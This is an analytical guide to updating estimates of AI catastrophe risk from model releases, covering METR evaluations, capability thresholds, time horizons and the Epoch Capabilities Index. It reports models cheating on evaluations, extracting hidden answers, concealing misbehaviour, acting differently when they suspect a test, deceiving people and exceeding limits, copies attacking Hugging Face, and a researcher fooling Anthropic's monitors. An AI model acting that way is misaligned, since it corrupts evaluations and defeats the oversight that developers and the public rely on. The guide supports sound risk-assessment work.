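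On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, so the delay affects a future model and leaves current ones on sale. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. She also lists "pausing model launches" among the company's voluntary practices, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the delay for a halt in releases.

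The announcement came 20 days after the filing about the research threshold, but the policy did not require the delay, and Amodei presented it as a proactive step. Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule that does resemble a trigger. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using the model for research to improve the capabilities of later models. The quoted condition is vague, but an embedded evaluator could check whether the company waited 14 days.

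### Reading a trigger from outside

When a developer declares that a model has met a threshold, an outside analyst learns that people with much better access to the model found the evidence strong enough to justify the consequences. How informative this is depends on how burdensome those consequences are. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and compares two developers. The first would have to pause for a long time after declaring the threshold met, so it makes the declaration in only half the cases where the capability is real and almost never otherwise. The second would only have to add monitoring, so it declares readily.

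| | Declaring is costly | Declaring is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of declaring if the capability is real | 50% | 90% |
| Probability of declaring if it is not | 2% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio if the threshold fires | 25 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio if it does not | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| New estimate if it fires | 86% | 69% |
| New estimate if it does not | 11% | 3% |

A company's declaration that a model has crossed a threshold is more convincing when crossing it requires a demanding response, but the absence of a declaration is then much less reassuring. Making the response milder, as Anthropic did, should therefore make the absence of a declaration more informative, provided the threshold's definition stays the same. A precautionary rating such as "cannot rule out" is weaker evidence of a capability than either developer's declaration, because a careful company will often give that rating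 to a model that turns out to lack the capability.

Crossing a capability threshold also provides evidence mostly about the early nodes of a scenario tree. OpenAI's rating of Astra is strong evidence that a model can break into hardened systems, but weak evidence about whether a criminal group will gain access to such a model or how long a power cut would last. The safeguards that come with the rating may even make those later steps less likely.

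When a threshold hasn't been triggered, the reason may be only that the framework doesn't cover the pathway, as with Mythos Preview and hacking. The threshold may also be set too high to catch smaller harms. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, not Critical, yet copies of it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Or the company may be late to declare that a threshold was crossed. If the models did cross the research threshold by 15 July, Anthropic took almost four months to declare it, far longer than the 30 days for a real-time reading.

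An analyst can reduce these problems by saving the exact wording of each threshold before a release and estimating how likely the developer is to declare it met. If the wording then changes, the analyst can test the new model against both the old and new definitions. For example, the absence of an AI R&D-4 declaration after February 2026 is no evidence that Anthropic's models remained below that level, because the company had stopped using that threshold.

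## Gathering evidence in the first days after a release

Evidence about a new model arrives in a fairly predictable order. The developer's account is available within minutes, outside tests take days or weeks, and it takes months to see signs of what attackers, customers and rivals did. The table lists the main sources for each period, the nodes they bear on and how each source usually misleads.

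| When | Source | Nodes it bears on | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Announcement | Pace of progress, pressure on rivals | The developer chooses the comparisons and the testers it quotes |
| First hours | System card | What the model can do, how well the safeguards hold | The tested version and settings may differ from what users get |
| First hours | Access terms | Whether a hostile group can use the model | Terms can change within weeks, as they did for Claude Fable 5 |
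| First hours | Price | How many copies an attacker or a research team can afford to run | A low price per word of output can hide a high cost per task |
| First week | Independent benchmark runs | Pace of progress | The model may have seen the questions in training, and scores depend on the set-up |
| First week | Evaluators' reports | Automated research, escape from control, sabotage | The evaluator may have tested an older version, on terms that let the developer edit the text |
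| First week | Early users | Failures and jailbreaks that tests missed | Striking cases spread fastest, and nobody counts the ordinary ones |
| First quarter | Misuse reports | Whether attackers use the model, and how successfully | Reports lag behind the misuse, and a developer that monitors more finds more |
| First quarter | Uptake | Gradual loss of control, how widely a flaw would spread | User numbers don't show which decisions people hand over |
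| First quarter | Rivals' responses | The race | Rivals may have planned their launches long before |

In the first hours, it makes sense to read the access terms and the price before the test results, because the terms and price change who can do what from that day on, while the test results mostly show what was already true of the model. In the system card, the analyst should note which version the developer tested, whether the safeguards were on, and which earlier model it was compared with.

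In the first week, the most useful results come from people the developer did not choose, but these results are rarely complete by then. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of its standard evaluations involves about 1,000 runs, followed by human checks for cheating, and takes at least one to two weeks. METR also skips some releases. In May 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. When METR does publish on launch day, the developer has given it early access, usually with conditions, so analysts who want evidence quickly often have to accept less independence.

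A month without reports of misuse is only weak evidence that no one is misusing the model. Suppose that 10% of serious misuse comes to light within 30 days and that false reports are rare. A month without reports then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 for misuse versus no misuse. If 60% comes to light within 90 days, the ratio for 90 days without reports is about 0.4, which is strong enough evidence to be worth waiting for.

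### How METR mapped GPT-5 onto three threat models

METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published on the model's launch day, 7 August 2025, is one of the clearest examples of a release mapped onto named pathways. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises it. METR spent three weeks on the version that reasons before answering, and asked whether it could enable any of three threats:

- **AI research automation:** the model makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast.
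- **Rogue replication:** the model obtains and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people, and evades shutdown.
- **Sabotage:** the model strategically misleads researchers about its abilities, or undermines further AI development.

These three are early nodes on the pathways of runaway acceleration and loss of control. A model that can do none of them cannot reach the later nodes, so METR did not have to estimate how likely those were.

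The main measurement was the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to about 4.5 hours.

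This number measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work alone. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. GPT-5's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

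METR went from the measurement to a conclusion in six steps:

1. It compared the horizon with earlier progress. OpenAI's o3 had reached 1 hour 30 minutes, and GPT-5 was about where the long-term trend predicted.
2. It checked that the failures were genuine. GPT-5 never succeeded on at least seven tasks, and METR was confident that lack of ability, not faulty tasks, explained this.
3. It looked for signs that the model was holding back. An automated monitor read the reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance.
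4. It asked OpenAI about the model's training and about internal results.
5. It compared the measured ability with what each threat would require, and judged the gap to be large.
6. It added a margin. The conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

METR tentatively concluded that all three threats were unlikely. Its evaluation includes the pathways, the nodes and the size of the safety margin, but not the probabilities that a complete mapping would need. The fifth step also depends heavily on judgement, because nobody knows what time horizon a tenfold acceleration of research would require.

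### What OpenAI had to promise

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability, that it hid the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. METR could not rule out the last two from outside, so it asked OpenAI for assurances about them.

OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that no direct training pressure had taught GPT-5 to disguise misaligned reasoning. It also said that the measured capabilities were consistent with the growth in training compute, and that the model's reasoning should be no harder to monitor than METR had assumed. It said it knew of no evidence against METR's main results and of no internal tools or techniques that drastically improved the model's performance.

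METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says these answers increased METR's confidence in the results. But the answers can be wrong if the developer misunderstands its own training. Google accidentally penalized written reasoning, which shows how a company could give such an assurance in good faith and be wrong. METR used almost the same list for OpenAI's next major coding model and stated that it had not verified the answers.

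### Extending the method to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

That model was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November 2025. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. The two figures imply a *β* of about 0.8 and a 29% chance of success on an eight-hour task, which is a full day's work.

METR then tested how much the result depended on its own choices. Counting cheating as success raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, but neither change affected the conclusion.

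The new part was a forecast of how long the horizons of OpenAI's models could be by April 2026. METR estimated how fast the horizons had been growing, along with the uncertainty in both that rate and the latest measurement. It allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already had an equally capable model for 60 days, then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. Most other ways of making the forecast gave less than 20 hours, which METR still considered too short for rogue replication or a tenfold acceleration of research.

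Part of the argument was that agents did worse in real work than in tests. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. That evidence was soon out of date, and by mid-2026 METR reported that agents inside AI companies were doing significant engineering work.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR estimated the time horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. This does not refute the forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models and assumed no break in the trend. The interval also includes the forecast's figure of 13 hours 25 minutes. But an analyst who had used that figure as a worst case for the whole industry would have been too confident. METR had also left general sabotage out of the November report, partly because a convincing assessment might need much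 closer work with the developer.

### When the tasks ran out

By the time of Mythos Preview, METR's tasks had become too easy. METR added the model to its public list on 8 May 2026 with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The table shows how the uncertainty grew. Its last column gives the time horizons would take to grow from the bottom of the interval to the top if they doubled every four months, the faster of the two trends METR had reported.

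| Model | Published | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 65 min to 4 h 30 min | 8 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 75 to 350 min | 9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 12 |
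| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | June 2026 | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | Over 270 h | Not given | Not given |

The intervals widened even though METR had enlarged its set of tasks. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond that of the hardest tasks, so a few results determine the estimate.

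METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

The wider the error interval, the less a measurement helps distinguish a model that is on trend from one that is six months ahead. Suppose the measurement lands exactly where a model six months ahead should be, and errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. By a rough calculation, an interval as wide as GPT-5's gives a likelihood ratio of about 60 in favour of "ahead" over "on trend". The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 7 if cheating counts as failure and 1.2 if the cheating runs are discarded. Comparisons between models are usually somewhat more reliable, because much of the error comes from the choice of tasks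 and affects all models alike. This advantage is smaller when one model cheats far more than the others.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well be right, but an analyst can't use it as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR partly assumed the trend in reaching it.

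Anthropic's models posed the same difficulty. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. The September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, compared with 170 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

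### Why early test results can be wrong

Testers may fail to get a model's best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated time horizon of less than an hour in OpenAI's own Codex harness and 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but a tester who had tried only Codex would still have thought the model much weaker than it was. Attackers with months to experiment may find a better set-up than anyone has in the first week.

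Contaminated benchmarks inflate a model's score. If a model memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions during training and can solve 40% of the rest, it scores 58%. To prevent this, METR keeps its tasks private and requires companies that host openly available models to retain no data from the tests. For a public benchmark, the best quick check is to try the model on similar problems that appeared after its training, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on recent browser flaws.

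When companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is also hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game these behavioural tests, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about this and changed its approach, and once it correctly identified the exact test. METR thought that consistently faking the results without detection would be significantly beyond current models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 took deceptive actions in about 4% of its test runs, compared with 8% for o3. But GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of the tests, and it did so less often in the runs where it acted covertly. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model suspected a test and behaved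 better.

The tested model may also differ from the one people use. GPT-5 switched between a fast model and a reasoning model, but METR tested only the reasoning model. OpenAI ran its own risk evaluations with a setting for longer answers that customers could not select. Testing can also happen well before launch. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to 23 September, 47 days before the launch.

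Accurate observations can still lead to the wrong inference. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and sometimes tried to conceal misbehaviour, and OpenAI had reported such incidents to METR. METR found the reports reassuring because they suggested OpenAI would also catch more serious misalignment. Yet weeks later, OpenAI failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The agents in that attack looked for hidden answers instead of solving their task, as METR had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol do on a smaller scale.

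METR warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Tests before a release cannot determine whether they have, since an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### What evaluators may publish

Developers usually control some of what an evaluator can make public, and the terms varied considerably during 2026.

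| Work | What the developer could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Withdraw without public notice, and redact its own non-public information | Publish the industry-wide report without approval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Publish anything based only on public information |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, September and November | Review and edit METR's draft summary | Decide whether to sign off the final text |
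| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Redact any part or veto publication | State that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information | Disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them |

OpenAI did not make METR change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential information. Still, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. If a developer can block an unfavourable report, a favourable one is weaker evidence, even if the developer never uses that power, because readers would not have seen an unfavourable version.

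Suppose an evaluator would reach a reassuring conclusion in 90% of cases if a model is safe and 30% if it is dangerous. A reassuring conclusion then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of safety. If the developer blocks every unfavourable report, readers who know an evaluation took place can infer the unfavourable conclusion from the missing report, and they learn as much as if it had been published. But if they don't know which models the evaluator tested, a missing report could mean either bad news or no test at all, so they learn much less from it. An analyst should therefore record which evaluators had access to a model, including any that have published nothing.

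### From single releases to whole companies

The GPT-5 evaluation had already exposed a weakness in testing models at launch. METR noted that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would have passed before it received access, because all three threats can arise from internal use or theft of the weights.

METR responded by assessing companies at regular intervals. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored the models.

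The report concerns "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them to finish, or appear to finish, the work. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

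Inside access can produce evidence about monitoring that no benchmark run from outside could. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Because current models need to reason in writing on hard tasks, METR thought they would find the same attack very hard.

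METR considers periodic assessments much more promising for evaluating misalignment than assessments of single models at launch. Periodic assessments cover unreleased models and depend less on one test score, but they are slow. The evidence in the Frontier Risk Report dates from 16 February to 16 March, and the report appeared on 19 May. For someone reading a release in June, the report was a good source on the baseline but not on what the new model had changed.

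The pilot was also a limited check on the companies. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It needed good relationships with the companies to do the work.

Embedded evaluators are meant to combine deep access with more frequent reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. METR publishes the results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

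In the first major assessment under these conditions, on research acceleration, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic may withhold information that could help competitors or malicious users, such as details of training and compute.

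An outside analyst can therefore learn that important evidence is missing but cannot check how METR interpreted it, and much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The assessment is better treated as an account from an organization with good access to the evidence than as a reproducible result.

### An evidence sheet for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The sheet below covers what an analyst could have recorded in the first 30 days. Most of it comes from Anthropic itself, in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) and the *System Card* (2026).

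The only outside report in the sheet, METR (2026), covers AI research. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not try to check compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment.

The row on research acceleration soon needed revision. Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of progress, but METR estimated roughly a doubling on well-specified tasks. METR's estimate came 44 days after the launch, two weeks too late for a real-time reading. It covered the company's whole research effort, so even a perfect test of Opus 5.5 would not have produced it.

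**Release:** Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026

**Baseline:** The day before, with Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 already in use

**Main change:** Performance close to Fable 5.1 on most work, at a running cost 40% below that of Opus 5

| Pathway and node | Evidence | Main weakness | What to look for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical misuse: the model helps someone make a weapon | Anthropic treats it as able to help with known weapons but not novel ones. It differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1 | Anthropic judged both the ability and the safeguards | Outside tests with safeguards on and off |
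| Cyberattack: a hostile group gets strong hacking help | It equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the system card. Anthropic found no critical jailbreak. In agent tests without the production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested | A failure to find a jailbreak depends on how hard people looked | Jailbreaks, misuse reports, changes to the classifiers |
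| Loss of control: the model oversteps its limits in real use | It has the best score so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and takes fewer irreversible actions than recent models | It may have learned to pass such tests, and METR did not assess its alignment | Incidents in real use, results from embedded evaluators |
| Runaway research: AI sharply accelerates AI development | It is at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 and, according to Anthropic, far from replacing its researchers | METR used five tasks, and Anthropic could edit its summary | Assessments of the whole company |
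| Race: a rival cuts testing or safeguards to catch up | OpenAI released two models about an hour later | This shows at most a change of launch time | Shorter test periods or weaker safeguards at rivals |

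## Calculating the size and direction of the update

After recording what they know about a release on an evidence sheet, an analyst still has to work out how far each estimate should move. This takes two calculations, one that treats the release as evidence and another that treats it as a cause.

### A worked example

A new model is usually indirect evidence about a catastrophe. It is evidence about the pace of AI progress, which affects how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose an analyst considers three hypotheses: progress is slower than the past trend, on the trend, or faster. A developer then launches a "strong" model, one that clearly beats the trend's prediction for its date. All the figures in the table are invented.

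| | Slow | Trend | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the release | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Probability of a strong release | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Product of the two | 2.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Probability after the release | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| Probability of the catastrophe | 2% | 5% | 12% |

The three products add up to 32.5%, which is how likely the analyst thought a strong release was. Dividing each product by 32.5% gives the probabilities after the release. The overall probability of the catastrophe is the average of the last row, weighted by how likely each hypothesis is:

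- Before: 0.25 × 2% + 0.50 × 5% + 0.25 × 12% = 6%
- After: 0.08 × 2% + 0.46 × 5% + 0.46 × 12% = 8%

The probability of fast progress nearly doubles, but the risk rises by only a third, because even fast progress leads to the catastrophe in just 12% of cases.

If no strong release had come, the same arithmetic would have lowered the estimate to about 5%. The possible rise is twice the possible fall because a strong release was about half as likely as its absence. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 6%. An analyst who raises the estimate after every impressive launch but never lowers it after a dull quarter is therefore making a mistake.

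The example also assumes that the analyst can recognise a strong release. Suppose instead that the first benchmark results are wrong a fifth of the time, in either direction. Under slow progress, the probability that a release looks strong is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, not 10%.

| Error rate | Looks strong if slow / trend / fast | Risk after a release that looks strong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% / 30% / 60% | 8.0% |
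| 20% | 26% / 38% / 56% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 42% / 46% / 52% | 6.3% |

Errors bring the three likelihoods closer together, which makes the update smaller. With an error rate of 50%, the results would be no more informative than a coin toss, and the estimate would stay at 6%.

### Why an on-trend release should change little

An on-trend release is most likely if progress is on trend. Suppose the probability is 60% in that case and 30% under either alternative. The next table shows how such a release affects the forecasts of three people who disagree only about the pace of progress.

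| What the forecaster expected (slow / trend / fast) | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly slow (70% / 25% / 5%) | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Almost certainly the trend (5% / 90% / 5%) | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Mostly fast (5% / 25% / 70%) | 9.8% | 8.8% |

The forecaster who expected the trend lowers their estimate only slightly, because the release makes fast progress a little less likely. The other two move their estimates towards the middle from opposite sides. The same launch can therefore alarm one person and relieve another, and both can be reasoning correctly.

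Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the time horizon grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, after growing 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Both increases fitted the long-term trend, so GPT-5 gave anyone already following that trend little reason to revise their forecast of the pace of progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To judge whether a release is on trend, an analyst needs a scale that outlasts single benchmarks, which stop separating models once the scores approach 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number. It borrows a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

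expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, which becomes its index score. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities at once from the available results, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. It does need at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

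Epoch AI's index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to those two, so a score has no meaning by itself. A five-point gain would take a model from 50% to 74% on a benchmark with a steep slope, such as ARC-AGI (*α* = 0.21), but only to 60% on WeirdML (*α* = 0.08). According to Epoch, five points also corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began.

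Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason at length before answering, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate for earlier kinds of model at 6 points a year. If five points still equal one doubling, 14 points a year is a doubling about every four months, close to the faster of METR's two trends. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and found a rate of 15 points a year after that. The difference hardly matters over a few months.

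The index is most relevant to the runaway acceleration pathway. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that the method can detect rapid accelerations like those that automated AI research might produce.

### Whether Claude Fable 5.2 beat the trend

Epoch's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, a record score of 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. The two launches were 67 days apart. The trend would have added about 2.6 points in that time, so the gain was roughly twice the expected size.

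Fable 5.2's score looks even more dramatic when compared with the trend line. Epoch's line, using data from 1 September, predicts about 168 for the launch date, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The model scored at the upper edge of that interval.

For this update, "fast" means that the pace doubled in June, when the data behind the line end, and "slow" means that it halved. The predictions for 9 November are 174 if progress is fast, 168 if it is on trend and 165 if it is slow. The upper half of Epoch's interval implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, so a score of 174 is about four times as likely under fast progress as under the trend. With the starting probabilities from the worked example, that score raises the probability of fast progress from 25% to 64% and the risk of the catastrophe from 6% to about 9.4%.

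That is a very large update from one number, and the index is not stable enough to support it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166. By November its score was 169. Claude Opus 5's score had also risen, from the 159 Smol AI reported around its launch to about 162 in Epoch's September table. Epoch refits every score as new results arrive and has changed how it calculates the uncertainty, so scores at the upper end of the scale may all have shifted together.

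If it did, the trend line should be about three points higher. Fable 5.2 is then midway between the trend and the fast prediction, the likelihood ratio between them drops from 4 to 1, and the risk rises only to 6.8%. If Epoch corrected only Astra's score, the trend line doesn't move and the larger update still holds. An analyst who didn't know about the revision could make a worse mistake by subtracting September's 166 from November's 174, which gives an increase of eight points instead of five.

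Ordinary measurement error adds to the doubt. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set a record in June, ran from 159 to 166. If two successive records have independent errors of that size, the true step behind a measured five points could be anywhere from half a point to nine and a half. The range is probably narrower, because models take many of the same benchmarks and some of the error cancels out.

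Epoch fits the line only to models that set a record on release, which also creates a selection effect. If five models have identical ability and each score is off by about two points in a random direction, the highest score will be 2.3 points too high on average, and that model will set the record. This has little effect on the line's slope, because every point was selected in the same way, but it places the line above the typical leading model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each scored about two points below the line in July. No model in Epoch's table beat Fable 5's record between 9 June and mid-August. Those two months were mild evidence of slower progress, which someone who looks only at the list of records will miss.

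Luck is a less likely explanation for Fable 5.2's record score, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within about a week. But it is unclear what the record means in practice. Hong (2026) tried both models on tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

The update also depends on prior expectations. Traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* had earlier given a 28% chance to a final record between 170 and 175 and a 45% chance to a higher one, which puts their median at about 174. Fable 5.2 was on schedule for anyone who shared that forecast.

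### From a general score to a pathway

A general index can hide the ability that matters for a particular pathway. Astra led the overall ranking in September and scored 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch's separate cyber index is a better starting point for the cyberattack pathway because it includes hacking benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

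Another index may also give a different answer. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. On Epoch's scale, it set a record. An analyst who states in advance which index will define a strong release can't pick the more convenient one afterwards.

Safeguards can also make scores harder to interpret. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 handed about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index to the older Opus 4.8. A score that includes those handovers describes what customers get, but it is less suitable for judging what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the classifiers.

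METR's estimate of a rough doubling at Anthropic also points to fast progress, but METR relied partly on benchmarks, as the index does. Multiplying the likelihood ratios from the two would therefore count some of the same results twice.

### How a release changes the risk

As a cause, a release can act through the six channels in the table.

| Channel | Direction | Observable within 30 days | Takes longer |
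|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Up | Outside tests of what the model does for a malicious user | Attacks that would have failed without it |
| Help to defenders | Down | Who has access, flaws reported, patches issued | Whether operators install the patches |
| Open weights | Mostly up | Whether the weights are public, downloads, copies without safeguards | Who runs the copies, and for what |
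| Safeguards | Down, compared with the same model without them | Access terms, refusal rates, published jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that attackers keep secret |
| Pressure on rivals | Mostly up | Launch dates, weakened safety commitments | Whether a rival cut its testing |
| Public and government response | Either | Suspensions, accusations, draft rules | Whether the rules take effect and work |

Outside test results sometimes come out before a developer takes the riskiest step, publishing the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a joint assessment. Forkast reported that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for the previous open-weight model. Leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder noted that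 K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. An analyst could therefore have known before the weights were published that K3 would give attackers more help than earlier open models, and that its safeguards would not stop them.

Now that K3's weights are public, people can copy the 1.4 terabytes and run the model offline, where nobody monitors its use and anyone with the skill can remove the safeguards. Open-weight models vary widely in how often they are downloaded. CAISI found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the same point. Low uptake limits harms that require many users, but it is far less reassuring about a large cyberattack, because one capable group needs only one copy.

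A rival's launch soon after a release is easy to observe but is very weak evidence that the release provoked it. Epoch's table lists 17 days between January and July 2026 on which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released models. After 16 of those days, one of the other two companies released a model within 30 days. Even if a provoked rival were certain to launch within 30 days, observing such a launch would have a likelihood ratio of only 17/16, or about 1.06.

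Governments can react just as quickly, and their reactions can raise or lower risk. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a US government request, both attackers and defenders lost access. After K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of covertly training on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, according to Forkast. Such an accusation may lead to tighter controls, but it can also worsen the rivalry between the US and China. DeepSeek-R1 had already set off market and political reactions in early 2025.

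### Offence and defence

Attackers and defenders use the same skill, since both need to find flaws in software. Which side gains depends on how fast defenders can repair what they find. A simple model is:

usable flaws = *N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

Here *N* is the number of flaws in a system, *a* is the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw, and *d* is the chance that the defender has already fixed it. If a system has 100 flaws, *a* is 10% and *d* is 20%, the attacker has 8 usable flaws.

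A new model then doubles *a* to 20%. A bank with a large security team also uses the model and raises *d* to 70%, which cuts its usable flaws from 8 to 6 and makes it safer than before. A water utility that can rarely take its equipment offline keeps a *d* of 20%, so its usable flaws double from 8 to 16. An organisation needs a *d* of 60% to be as safe as it was before the release. The utility matters more than the bank for the catastrophe pathway, so an analyst who counts patches issued in the first month may be looking at the wrong organisations.

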